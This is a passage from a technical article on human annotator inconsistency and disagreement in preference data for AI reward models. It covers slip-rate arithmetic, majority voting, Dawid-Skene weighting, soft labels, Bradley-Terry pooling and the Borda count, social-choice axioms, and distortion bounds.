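The 18.6% is also difficult to reproduce from the paper's appendix. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed the result for 17 prompts, which is 11.3% if the test included all 150. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The total is 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which may be how the researchers got 18.6%.

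Many of the prompts are borderline, so choosing a random half of the annotators would probably flip some labels too, but the paper does not report this comparison. A changed label is also not necessarily better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators would improve a reward model.

These data give developers little help in screening annotators for inconsistency in advance. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency in either dataset. Among the PluriHarms annotators, inconsistency also varied gradually, with no separate group of obviously unreliable people.

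### How much disagreement could slips explain?

Test-retest consistency shows how much people would disagree even if they all wanted the same thing. Suppose every annotator has a stable preference on every pair but sometimes records the wrong choice by accident. If the chance of a slip is e, the chance r that someone records the same choice twice is

r = (1 - e)² + e²

Annotators who judge the same pair twice can repeat their choice either by recording the right one both times or by slipping both times. If people repeat their choices 80% of the time, the chance of a slip each time is about 11%.

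Two people with the same preference would also agree 80% of the time, because they match when neither slips or both do. Two people with opposite preferences would agree only when exactly one of them slips, which happens 20% of the time. If d is the share of pairs on which two people have opposite preferences, then

agreement = (1 - d) × r + d × (1 - r)

d = (r - agreement) / (2r - 1)

With 63% agreement and 80% test-retest consistency, this gives 0.17 / 0.60, so two annotators would truly prefer different responses on about 28% of pairs. Out of 100 pairs, they would record different choices on 23 of those 28 and, because of slips, on 14 of the 72 where they prefer the same response. About 14 of the 37 recorded disagreements would therefore be errors.

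The answer changes a lot with test-retest consistency:

| Test-retest consistency | Chance of a slip | Opposite preferences if agreement is 63% | Opposite preferences if agreement is 73% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 20% | 14% of pairs | No solution |
| 74% | 15% | 23% | 2% |
| 80% | 11% | 28% | 12% |
| 90% | 5% | 34% | 21% |
| 100% | 0% | 37% | 27% |

The 68% is the overall result from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, and the 63% is the agreement between Anthropic's crowdworkers and researchers. These figures come from different people judging different responses, so the 14% is not an estimate for either dataset. One cell has no solution because, under these assumptions, two people cannot agree with each other more often than they repeat their own choices. This shows the danger of combining such figures.

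The calculation also assumes that there are only two options, that slips are independent, that everyone is equally likely to slip, and that slips are no more common on pairs where people have opposite preferences. It assumes that annotators don't remember their earlier answers, because remembering would make them look more consistent than they are. If someone changes their mind between sessions, the calculation treats it as a slip.

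The formula can be especially misleading when some annotators are more consistent than others. For example, half of the annotators might never slip and all prefer the same responses, while the other half click at random. The careful annotators repeat their choices every time and the others do so half the time, so average test-retest consistency is 75%. Two randomly chosen annotators agree 62.5% of the time. The formula would then imply opposite preferences on 25% of pairs, although no two annotators have opposing preferences. Developers therefore need test-retest results for each annotator as well as the average.

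### Telling mistakes from differences of opinion

Developers can collect those results by repeating some items without telling annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with a minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per person. They recommend placing at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, preferably with the repeat in a different session. In their example, 10,000 judgments cost $5,000, and repeating 5% adds $250.

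Reversing the order of the responses on the second showing helps detect position bias. Someone who always clicks the left response would look consistent if the order stayed the same, but would contradict themselves on every reversed pair. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* combines reversed pairs with catch items, in which both responses are identical. Annotators gave the identical responses the maximum similarity score in 46 of 48 judgments. Catch items can reveal inattention, but they are too easy to show whether someone understands difficult pairs.

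Repeating items also fails to catch annotators who are consistently wrong. An annotator who misunderstands the instructions, or reads "helpful" differently from the developer, may make the same choice every time. Developers can find these cases by asking annotators to explain their choices.

Researchers have tested written explanations mainly on natural language inference, where annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) reports that people often chose different labels because they were judging different parts of the sentence. On about 13% of items, people chose the same label but understood the text differently, so an agreement score would count their answers as matches.

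*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) compares annotators' labels with the kind of reasoning in their explanations. It covers two datasets, including one from *VariErr NLI* (2024), which aims to separate annotation errors from legitimate variation. When two annotators used the same kind of reasoning, they were highly likely to give the same label. This suggests that many label differences come from different ways of reading the text, although people may also adapt their explanation to a label they have already chosen.

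Annotators' explanations could separate cases that look identical in a preference dataset's votes. In the ibuprofen example, an annotator who chooses the long response because it is complete is expressing a priority. An annotator who chooses it because "it says ibuprofen is safe for me" has misread it, which the developer can confirm by checking the text.

Developers can also prevent some errors before collecting data. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend training annotators with practice rounds, keeping tasks short to limit fatigue, and running a small pilot. When annotators disagree in the pilot, developers should check whether the instructions were unclear, someone made a mistake, or the question depends on personal judgment. They can clarify unclear instructions, but should not use instructions to remove disagreement that comes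 from personal judgment.

How to treat the remaining disagreement depends on the task, and Kraus and Kroll distinguish three types:

- Counting how often a name appears in a document has one right answer, so disagreement is error.
- Labelling what an image shows can follow clear guidelines, but some images are ambiguous.
- Deciding whether a text is sexist depends on people's beliefs and experiences, so researchers should expect disagreement and record it.

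Detailed rules can create agreement without making the labels more useful. Kraus and Kroll describe a project at UCLA that classified violence on television and worked hard to get annotators to agree. It put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same violence category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

A single preference judgment can involve all three types of task. An annotator comparing two medical answers may have to check a fact, interpret an unclear question and decide how much detail they want. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking about specific qualities separately, which would let a developer correct a factual mistake without overruling an annotator's preference about length. They also suggest an "unsure" option, so that annotators without an opinion do not have to invent one. If many choose it for the same item, the developer can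 review the question before training on the answers.

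## What do majority votes and averages remove?

Suppose five annotators still disagree about a pair after a developer has clarified the instructions and removed the careless clicks. The usual next step is to take a majority vote or average their scores. This works well if the remaining disagreement comes from mistakes, because mistakes tend to cancel out. But if the annotators want different things, it removes the minority's preference.

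### The case for voting

Imagine that one response in a pair really is better, and that each annotator has a 70% chance of picking it. If five annotators judge the pair independently, a majority of them will be right 84% of the time:

P(at least 3 of 5 right) = 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

With eleven annotators, the majority is right 92% of the time. This is an example of the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists its conditions as a choice between two options, a majority vote, and voters who are independent and competent, meaning right more often than wrong. Spiekermann's *Jury theorems* explains that under these conditions, larger groups are more likely to choose correctly, and their chance of doing so approaches certainty as they grow.

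Voting helps less, or even does harm, when the conditions fail. If a false response sounds so confident that each annotator has only a 40% chance of choosing the true one, a majority of five will be right just 32% of the time. If all five annotators skim the text and make the same mistakes, their majority is no more reliable than one annotator.

Majority votes can increase agreement only modestly in real preference data. Gooding and Mansoor note that in OpenAI's summarization data, taking the most common answer from three annotators could raise agreement from 72% to 77%. When OpenAI's researchers discussed the comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. Discussion lets people point out what others missed, although it can also lead them to give in to others.

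The theorem also needs a correct answer, and a choice between a warm reply and a blunt one may not have one.

### Weighting annotators by reliability

A majority vote counts careful and careless annotators equally. Dawid and Skene introduced an alternative in 1979, which estimates how reliable each annotator is without knowing the right answers. *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) describes it as a loop between labels and reliabilities. In a typical version, the developer:

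1. starts with the majority label for each item;
2. estimates each annotator's reliability from how often they match these labels;
3. works out the most probable labels again, giving reliable annotators more weight;
4. repeats the last two steps until the labels stop changing.

For example, two annotators who are each right 90% of the time choose response A, while three who are each right 60% of the time choose B. B wins a plain vote. But if A is correct, the chance of seeing these five choices is 0.9² × 0.4³, or about 0.052. If B is correct, it is 0.1² × 0.6³, or about 0.002. If both responses were equally likely to be correct before the vote, A is 96% likely to be correct after it.

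Such weighting can work very well when some annotators are unreliable. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators, two of whom were wrong more often than right. With five judgments per item, majority voting recovered 87.3% of the true labels and Dawid-Skene recovered 94.4%. Replacing the two bad annotators with mediocre ones reduced Dawid-Skene's advantage to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points.

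Every item in that simulation had one true label. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, identifies this as the method's central assumption. If each item has a single hidden answer, an annotator who gives a different answer must be unreliable.

This assumption can penalize careful people with unusual preferences. Suppose everyone prefers the same response on 60 of 100 pairs, but a small group that likes short answers disagrees with the majority on the other 40. A member of this group who never makes a mistake matches the majority label 60% of the time. Someone who shares the majority's taste but mislabels one pair in five matches it 80% of the time. Dawid-Skene weights each vote by the logarithm of the odds that the annotator is right, so the careless person's vote would count more than three times as much as the careful person's.

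The method can even reverse a vote. If the group disagreed with the majority on 70 pairs instead of 40, its members would appear to be right only 30% of the time, and their votes for the short response would count as evidence that the long one is better.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) simulated 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority group. Each of 500 items received five labels, and the groups held opposite opinions on some items. Majority voting, Dawid-Skene and three related methods recovered the majority's opinions accurately but got the minority's wrong more often as the groups disagreed on a larger share of items. Part of this result is unavoidable, since one label cannot match two opposing opinions.

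The simulation also tested how well these methods identify careless annotators. For MACE, a later method related to Dawid-Skene, estimates of annotators' competence had a correlation of 0.58 with their true competence. The correlation was 0.81 for the researchers' own method, which infers a separate label for each group. A developer using the older kind of method could therefore mistake good annotators with different opinions for bad ones.

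NUTMEG has an advantage here because the simulated data match its assumption that everyone in a group holds the same opinion. It also requires each annotator's group as an input. Demographic traits explained little of the variation in harm ratings in PluriHarms, so they may be a poor basis for those groups. Ivey and colleagues suggest that developers could instead group annotators by how they behave.

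*Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) warns about the same danger in models that predict each annotator's labels separately. If a developer weights those predictions to match the majority label as closely as possible, annotators who often disagree with the majority may have even less influence than in an ordinary majority vote.

### What a single label hides

Majority voting records both a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote as "B chosen", so the reward model gets the same label for a pair that divided the annotators as for a pair they all agreed on.

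Voting also makes minority views rarer in the dataset than they are among annotators. If 20% of annotators prefer the blunt reply to the panicking speaker and the developer picks five at random, the blunt reply wins only 5.8% of the time. Here is the chance of winning for views of different sizes:

| Share of annotators who hold the view | One annotator | Vote of three | Vote of five | Vote of eleven |
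|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 7.8% |
| 40% | 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 24.7% |

The 30% row repeats the calculation from the jury theorem example, with a minority view in place of the wrong answer. The result is the same whether the 30% made a mistake or want something different, so adding annotators removes more minority preferences along with more errors.

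Averages also hide disagreement. Scores of 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5 average 3.4, as do scores of 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4. Three annotators thought the first response was very good and two thought it was very bad, while all five found the second acceptable.

Averaging and voting can also produce opposite labels. Suppose all five annotators give a competing response a 4. It beats the divisive response on average, 4 to 3.4. But the three annotators who gave the divisive response a 5 would choose it in a direct comparison, so the divisive response would win a vote 3 to 2. A developer who picks one of these rules is deciding whether to favour the response most annotators like best or the one that avoids strong dislike.

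### What soft labels keep

A soft label preserves the size of the split, so the 3–2 vote becomes 0.6 and 0.4, and the unanimous vote becomes 1 and 0. A model trained on these targets can learn to be less certain about the first pair, while a majority label pushes it towards certainty on both.

A soft label doesn't record who dissented. If five annotators judge the same ten pairs and split 4–1 on each, the soft labels are 0.8 and 0.2 for every pair, whether one person dissents all ten times or each annotator dissents twice. Someone who dissents every time probably has a different preference or has misunderstood the instructions, whereas dissent spread evenly across annotators looks more like occasional slips or reactions to particular pairs. A developer needs each annotator's judgments to tell these cases apart.

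Soft labels from a few people can also miss a minority view. If 20% of annotators hold a view, a random group of five has a 33% chance of including none of them, and the soft label would then show complete agreement.

In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) recommend publishing each annotator's labels, preferably anonymously, along with demographic information when developers can share it responsibly. Dataset users can calculate a majority vote or a soft label from the individual labels, but they cannot recover the individual labels from either.

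### Whose labels does the vote drop?

Prabhakaran and colleagues tested whether majority labels represent everyone equally by comparing each annotator's labels with the majority's on eight tasks. Six involved recognizing emotions in text, and the other two were sentiment and hate speech. For disgust, 27 of 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority label. For sentiment, more than 450 of 1,481 annotators had similarly low agreement.

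A low kappa does not show that these annotators had a coherent view of their own. Some may have been careless, and kappa can be low for a rare label even when two people usually agree. However, the majority label includes the annotator's own vote, which makes agreement look higher.

In the sentiment data, White annotators agreed with the majority label more than Black annotators did (average kappa 0.42 versus 0.37), a statistically significant difference. Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant. Individual scores varied much more than the group averages. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random White annotator would agree with the majority more than a random Black annotator about 55% of the time. The reported test implies about 2,390 data points, but the dataset has only 1,481 annotators, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. The evidence that majority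 votes leave out many individuals' views is therefore stronger than the evidence that they leave out a particular group's.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines how training on majority labels affects a model. It uses HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 social media posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. Annotators disagreed on 950 posts in the test set, and 405 of these disagreements (42.6%) were only between "hate speech" and "offensive".

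The researchers trained three versions of BERT-base, a small language model from 2018. The first learned from majority labels and the second from soft labels. The third learned to predict each of 106 annotators' labels separately, and the researchers averaged its predictions.

| Training target | Accuracy on unanimous posts | Accuracy on split posts | Confidence when wrong on "hate speech" or "offensive" splits |
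|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71.0% |
| Soft label | 80.2% | 57.7% | 64.8% |
| Individual annotators' labels | 82.6% | 54.5% | 49.5% |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude from the low accuracy on split posts that changing the training method cannot repair the labels, and that developers should change how they collect judgments. But accuracy here means matching the majority label. When three annotators split 2–1, only two match it, so annotators would average 67% on these posts and 100% on unanimous ones. A model's accuracy would therefore fall on split posts even if voting had not damaged the labels. Accuracy also does not measure whether a soft-label model correctly predicts a 60/40 split, so scoring against soft labels would be a fairer test.

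The last column is better evidence of what a majority label removes. The model trained on majority labels was much more confident in its wrong answers on these contested posts than the models trained on data that kept the disagreement. Lower confidence on such posts would help a moderation system decide which ones to send to a person.

Annotators had also highlighted the words that supported their labels. On posts where they were divided between "hate speech" and "offensive", people who chose different labels highlighted much the same words, overlapping about as much as people who chose the same label. This suggests that they noticed the same content but disagreed about which label it deserved. The researchers had three annotators per post and no information about who they were, so they could not rule out ordinary mistakes.

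The study covers one dataset and one small model, and does not include tests of a reward model. Its category counts add up to 1,924 posts, but the reported test set size is 1,892.

### When more than one answer is acceptable

A vote can also remove a response that most annotators would accept. Someone asking when Malaysia became independent might accept 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A forced choice makes annotators pick one even if they think both are reasonable.

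In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge responses to 107 prompts about local culture, language and politics. Three participants judged the same three responses to each prompt, marking each response as acceptable or not, so they could accept all of them or none. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by at least two of the three participants. Picking a single winner for any of these prompts would discard at least one response that a majority accepted.

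The 79% sounds like evidence that participants shared several distinct views of what makes a good answer. But participants were generous, accepting 625 of 963 responses, or 65%. We can check how often two responses would reach a majority if every acceptance were an independent event with that probability. This is our own arithmetic, and Chua and colleagues do not report it:

- One response gets at least two acceptances out of three with probability 3 × 0.649² × 0.351 + 0.649³ = 0.717.
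- At least two of the three responses reach that level with probability 3 × 0.717² × 0.283 + 0.717³ = 0.805.

Chance alone would therefore give about 80%, almost exactly what the study found. The same assumption also comes close to most of its other counts:

| Result | Observed | Expected from independent acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with two or more majority-accepted responses | 85 of 107 | 86 |
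| Prompts with two or more unanimously accepted responses | 23 of 107 | 20 |
| Participant accepted none of the three responses | 6 of 321 | 14 |
| Participant accepted one | 90 of 321 | 77 |
| Participant accepted two | 140 of 321 | 142 |
| Participant accepted all three | 85 of 321 | 88 |

The largest relative difference is that participants rejected all three responses less often than expected. Perhaps some felt they should accept at least one.

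Chua and colleagues argue that participants were not accepting responses indiscriminately, because between 71% and 100% of the responses each person accepted had majority support. But if participants accepted responses independently, at least one of the other two would agree with 88% of a person's acceptances, so this range does not rule out chance.

Choosing a single winner still discards other acceptable responses. If people find 65% of responses acceptable, this will happen often, whatever their reasons. Because of the calculation, though, the 79% is not evidence that shared cultural perspectives lie behind the discarded responses. Participants' written explanations are better evidence. In one case, participants valued a response about solidarity with Gaza at work because it balanced moral principle with career obligations, although a more practical response won. The researchers present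 such cases as illustrations, so we do not know how common they are.

The study also reports that response A won 57 prompts, B won 36 and C won 14, although B received the most acceptances overall. Forty-four prompts had no unique winner, and the paper does not specify how the researchers broke those ties, so some of A's lead may come from the tie-breaking rule.

### Does removing disagreement improve reward models?

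Some of the best results in reward modelling come from strict filtering. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million after checks by people and AI. In an experiment on an earlier collection of 16 million pairs, adding checked pairs steadily raised the initial model's scores, while adding 12 million unchecked pairs brought no improvement.

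The filter did not mainly remove disagreements between human annotators. The researchers put all the pairs with human labels into the first stage, which covered about a million pairs. Most of the 12 million came from the second stage, so AI or automatic rules presumably produced their labels.

A smaller experiment in the same paper tested how much human checking helps. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their checks raised the average benchmark score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had a description of the task and guidelines for judging it, and 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and AI tools. Annotators with search engines can catch false claims, so much of the benefit probably came from correcting errors.

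Liu and colleagues have some evidence against mixing conflicting preferences. In early experiments, reward models trained on pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant patterns, such as the text's formatting. They call these findings "under-studied" and give no figures. They gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded pairs when an annotator could not decide which response was better.

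This approach gives a small group a lot of influence. Fewer than 20 annotators checked the data, following guidelines for each pair. The researchers then trained a reward model on the checked judgments and used it with other models to filter millions more pairs. They acknowledge that their process may not fully capture minority preferences.

Their benchmarks would not reveal such a loss. Several test whether a reward model prefers the correct answer to a factual, mathematical or coding question. One uses ordinary people's preferences, on which the main 8-billion-parameter model scored 77.3%, compared with 64.2% for the best earlier open reward models of the same type. But that benchmark also counts one winner per pair, so a model can score higher on it while becoming worse at predicting the choices of people who disagree with the majority.

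Gooding and Mansoor's experiment seems to show the opposite, since their most accurate reward model was trained on pairs with a range of agreement levels. They also compared the models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order. The model trained on mixed agreement matched the experts better on coherence (0.54 versus 0.35 for the high-agreement model) and on choosing relevant content (0.74 versus 0.51). But the high-agreement model was much better at judging whether a summary was factually consistent with its source (0.75 versus 0.35).

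These results are compatible with Skywork's, because a pair can have a correct label and still divide annotators. Skywork's annotators used search engines and other tools to find wrong labels, while Gooding and Mansoor selected pairs by how much people agreed. Reliable labels help a reward model learn to recognize factual errors, and contested pairs help it learn finer distinctions of quality.

The reliability of a majority label also depends on the size of the split. If 80% of annotators would prefer a response, a majority vote of five picks it 94% of the time, so the label is dependable. If only 55% would prefer it, the vote picks the less popular response 41% of the time. Labels for such pairs are close to random, which may be why the model trained on the lowest-agreement set did worst. Instead of discarding these pairs, a developer could use soft labels. With enough annotators, a soft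 label near 0.55 would record that people are almost evenly divided.

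## What does a Bradley-Terry model do with conflicting preferences?

A Bradley-Terry model trained on every judgment, instead of on majority votes, still assigns each response a single score. The resulting ranking can differ both from what most annotators prefer and from what would benefit users most on average.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues study preference data with hidden context, meaning anything that affects a judgment but is not given to the reward model. One example is the annotator's identity. Another is whether the annotator was judging helpfulness or harmlessness, when a dataset mixes the two.

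Their theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each response any score. Under these conditions, one response gets a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count, which is its average share of wins against other responses.

The proof starts from the Bradley-Terry loss. Training raises a response's score if it wins more often than the model predicts, and lowers the score if it wins less often. The loss is smallest when these pressures balance, so for each response A:

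sum of predicted chances that A wins = sum of observed shares that A wins

Both sums run over all the other responses. The totals have to match, but the individual pairs do not.

Suppose A has a higher score than B. The model gives A a better chance than B of beating any other response, and a better than even chance of beating B. A's predicted total is therefore higher than B's. Since predicted and observed totals match, A's observed total is also higher, and so is its Borda count. Responses with equal scores have equal totals, so the two rankings are identical.

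Developers often add a penalty on large scores, called regularization, so the predicted win rates no longer exactly match the observed ones. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that a response's observed win rate then equals its predicted win rate plus a term proportional to its score. Both parts increase with the score, so the ranking still follows the Borda count.

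### How the majority's choice can come second

Suppose five annotators each judge every pair of three responses, A, B and C, and the developer trains on all fifteen judgments. Three annotators prefer A to B and B to C. The other two prefer B to C and C to A.

| Comparison | Annotators who chose the first response | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
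| B over C | 100% | 82% |

A beats both B and C by 3 votes to 2, but B has the highest Borda count. A's vote shares add up to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, B's to 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4, and C's to 0.4 + 0 = 0.4.

Only differences between scores matter, so we can set A's score to 0. The best-fitting scores are then about 0.31 for B and -1.24 for C. The model predicts that people will choose B over A 58% of the time, although 60% of the annotators chose A.

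The predictions still match the observed totals. A's predicted shares are 0.42 and 0.78, which sum to 1.2, the same as its observed total. The model gets the individual pairs wrong because no set of three scores can reproduce all three results. The unanimous vote for B over C requires a large gap between them, but the other two results put A only slightly above each of them. Collecting more judgments from the same population would not fix this.

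If the developer took a majority vote on each pair before training, the labels would be A over B, A over C and B over C, and a reward model trained on them would rank A highest. The winner therefore depends on when the developer combines the fifteen judgments.

### How strong preferences get lost

A comparison doesn't record how much someone cares, which is how the low-income minority lost its financial-aid advice in Siththaranjan and colleagues' college-admissions example. We can attach invented utilities to the example, where a utility is a number for how much a response benefits someone:

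| Users | Aid information | Other content |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, with little need for aid | 0 | 1 |
| 20%, with great need for aid | 10 | 0 |
| Average over all users | 2 | 0.8 |

If everyone chooses the response that benefits them more, other content wins 80% of the comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry model scores it 1.39 points higher than the aid information. Yet the aid information has the higher average utility, at 2 compared with 0.8. The votes would be the same if the information were worth 1,000 to the low-income users instead of 10.

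With more responses to compare, strength of preference can affect the result indirectly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a response's Borda count is the average, over people, of its position in each person's own ranking. Someone who loves a response may raise its count by ranking it above many others, but they can't raise it any further once they have ranked it first.

Pooling can go against both the majority and average utility. In an example from the same paper, 60% of people value response A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Response B is valued at 3 by 90% of people and at 1 by the rest, and everyone values response C at 2. A has the highest average utility, at 6 compared with 2.8 for B and 2 for C, and it wins 60% of its comparisons with each alternative. But the model ranks B first because B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and 90% with C, so its win rates add up to 1.3, compared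 with 1.2 for A.

No method that uses only the comparisons can always identify which response has the higher average value. Suppose half of a population values B at 3 points more than A and the other half values it at 1 point less, so the average favours B. In a second population, half values B at 1 point more than A and half at 3 points less, so the average favours A. Both populations split 50/50 when they compare the two responses, so their choices don't show which average is which. Procaccia and colleagues prove a related result for noisy choices. Even with two annotators, two responses and unlimited data, an estimate of the average scores can be arbitrarily far off.

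Numerical ratings contain more information. A model trained to predict them by minimizing squared error converges to their average, which would favour the aid information if users could report the utilities in the table. But a 1-to-5 scale limits the gap they can report to 4 points. If the 20% reported a gap of 4 and the 80% reported a gap of 1 in the other direction, the two options would have the same average rating.

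### When pooling works well

Pooling works best when annotators differ only by random error. If they all share the same underlying scores for the responses, and their choices vary as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, the fitted differences between scores approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate. The share of dissenting votes then helps the model estimate how close two responses are, information that a majority label would discard.

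Annotators can also differ in taste. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, under a mild condition on its shape. For example, the result holds for independent deviations that follow the same bell curve for every response. It doesn't apply when one response divides people much more than another, as the aid information does, because the deviations then follow different distributions.

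The Borda count is a reasonable rule in its own right. In the five-annotator example, everybody ranks B first or second, whereas two people rank A last. A developer who wants a broadly acceptable answer might prefer B even though A wins the vote. Giving less weight to extreme preferences hurts the low-income students, but it also prevents a small group with very intense preferences from determining the model's behaviour, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

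There is also a practical reason to use it. Among voting rules that award points for each place in a voter's ranking, the Borda count is essentially the only one that developers can calculate from the share of votes on each pair. The others need full rankings, which annotators seldom provide. But developers can use the same shares to see which responses win by majority, so a developer who wants A to come first can use the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by their majority wins and losses against the others.

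### Changing the comparisons can change the winner

In the five-annotator example, B ranks first only because C is in the dataset. With just A and B, the model would give A a 60% chance of being preferred. Including C raises B's score relative to A's because all five annotators prefer B to C, but only three prefer A to C.

The model's results also depend on how often each pair is compared, even if annotators' preferences stay the same. If the dataset contained twice as many comparisons between A and B as between the other pairs, A and B would tie. With ten times as many, the model would predict that A is preferred to B 58% of the time.

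This affects public leaderboards as well as reward models. On Chatbot Arena, users compare responses from two anonymous language models, and the site ranks the models with a Bradley-Terry fit. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that the site shows new and highly ranked models more often, and warn that such rankings are very sensitive to which pairs people see.

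Near-duplicates have a similar effect. If the developer adds a copy of C with one adjective changed, and annotators treat it just like C, B gets a second unanimous win and A gets another 3–2 win. The model's predicted probability that B beats A rises from 58% to 68%.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard method is vulnerable to such copies. Their alternative gives less weight to responses that resemble others in the dataset. If C and its copy each counted half, the prediction would return to 58%. In their test on responses to a single prompt, with language models as annotators, near-duplicates changed the standard scores significantly more than the weighted ones. The test does not show how much duplicates distort large human preference datasets.

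Annotators can also influence the result by misreporting their preferences. Suppose two of the three people who rank A first falsely claim to prefer C to B. B's share against C falls from 100% to 60%, which reduces its total from 1.4 to 1.0. A still has 1.2, so it now comes first, even though neither annotator lied about A.

Such incentives are well known in voting theory, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that they carry over to reward models through the Borda theorem. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a training method strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. In principle, the pooled Bradley-Terry model is not strategyproof. To exploit it, annotators would need to care about the final model and have some idea of how others will vote. This is more plausible when a company trains on feedback from its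 users than when it pays people to judge unfamiliar prompts.

### Can the model overrule a unanimous preference?

Researchers in social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, often judge voting rules by conditions called axioms. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, test reward models against two of them:

- **Pareto optimality:** if everyone prefers one response to another, the final ranking must do so too.
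- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the model is able to produce it, the model must produce that ranking.

The five-annotator example violates the second condition, because the majority's ranking is A, B, C and the model's is B, A, C. The example cannot violate the first condition, because a response that everyone prefers to another always has a higher Borda count.

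Ge and colleagues prove that a linear reward model can violate both. Such a model describes each response with a fixed list of numerical features and scores it with a weighted sum of them, so changing the weight on one feature changes the score of every response that has it.

To illustrate the proof, suppose that responses differ in two features, length and quality of sources. Response A is two units longer than C, B is one unit longer than C, and both are one unit better sourced than C. Sixty percent of annotators like length but care much more about sources, so they rank A over B over C. The other 40% dislike length and ignore sources, so they rank C over B over A.

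The proof then adds a near-copy of each response. D, the copy of C, is slightly shorter and slightly better sourced. All the annotators prefer D to C, the majority because of its sources and the minority because of its length.

The best Bradley-Terry fit gives A, B and C evenly spaced scores of about 0.54, 0.27 and 0. Length alone can produce this spacing, so the model puts almost no weight on sources. It scores D below C because D is shorter, even though every annotator prefers D to C.

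Ge and colleagues' theorem also covers other common loss functions, even when developers have each annotator's complete ranking. But it assumes fixed features, and developers usually change the features by adjusting the underlying language model while training a reward model. The theorem therefore does not show that deployed models reverse unanimous preferences.

They also propose a linear rule that satisfies both conditions. It fills the ranking from the top, each time picking the response with the most majority wins among those the model can place there without reversing a unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents another algorithm for linear reward models, which produces fewer violations of the two conditions than a linear Bradley-Terry model.

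### How much average utility can pooling lose?

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss with a quantity called distortion:

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility achieved

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means users get half the benefit they could have had. The bounds below are for the worst possible population, so results for a typical population may be much better.

The analysis covers one prompt at a time, assumes unlimited comparisons and puts every utility between 0 and 1. It also assumes that each person chooses noisily, according to their own Bradley-Terry model. The parameter β sets how decisive people are. If someone picks the worst possible response over the best possible one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6.

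This noise makes comparisons more informative, because people with weak preferences choose less consistently. On a scale from 0 to 1, the financial-aid utilities of 10 and 1 become 1 and 0.1. With β at 4.6, the low-income users choose the aid information 99% of the time, while the others choose their preferred content only 61% of the time. Overall, the aid information wins 51% of comparisons, so pooling now gives the same answer as average utility.

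Whether pooling loses strong preferences therefore depends partly on how people with mild preferences behave. In the small retest experiment with ChatGPT users, people repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones, which fits the assumption, but the difference could be due to chance.

Even with this helpful noise, some loss is unavoidable. Suppose 10% of users get a utility of 1 from response A and 0 from any other response. The other 90% get 0 from A and 0.048 from every other response. The first group chooses A 99% of the time and the second about 45% of the time, so A wins half of its comparisons overall. Comparisons between the other responses also split evenly. If each user contributes one comparison, no rule can identify A as the best response, even though A's average utility is 0.10 and each other response averages 0.043.

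This construction gives a general lower bound when there are many responses:

distortion ≥ (β / 2) × (1 + exp(-β)) / (1 - exp(-β))

For β of 4.6, the bound is 2.34. The upper bound for the Borda count is the square of this expression, or about 5.5.

| Method, with β at 4.6 | Worst-case distortion without a limit on tuning | Worst-case distortion with a limit on tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | More than 2.34, at most 5.5 | No general upper bound; at least exponential growth as β rises |
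| Nash learning | 2.34 | 2.34 |

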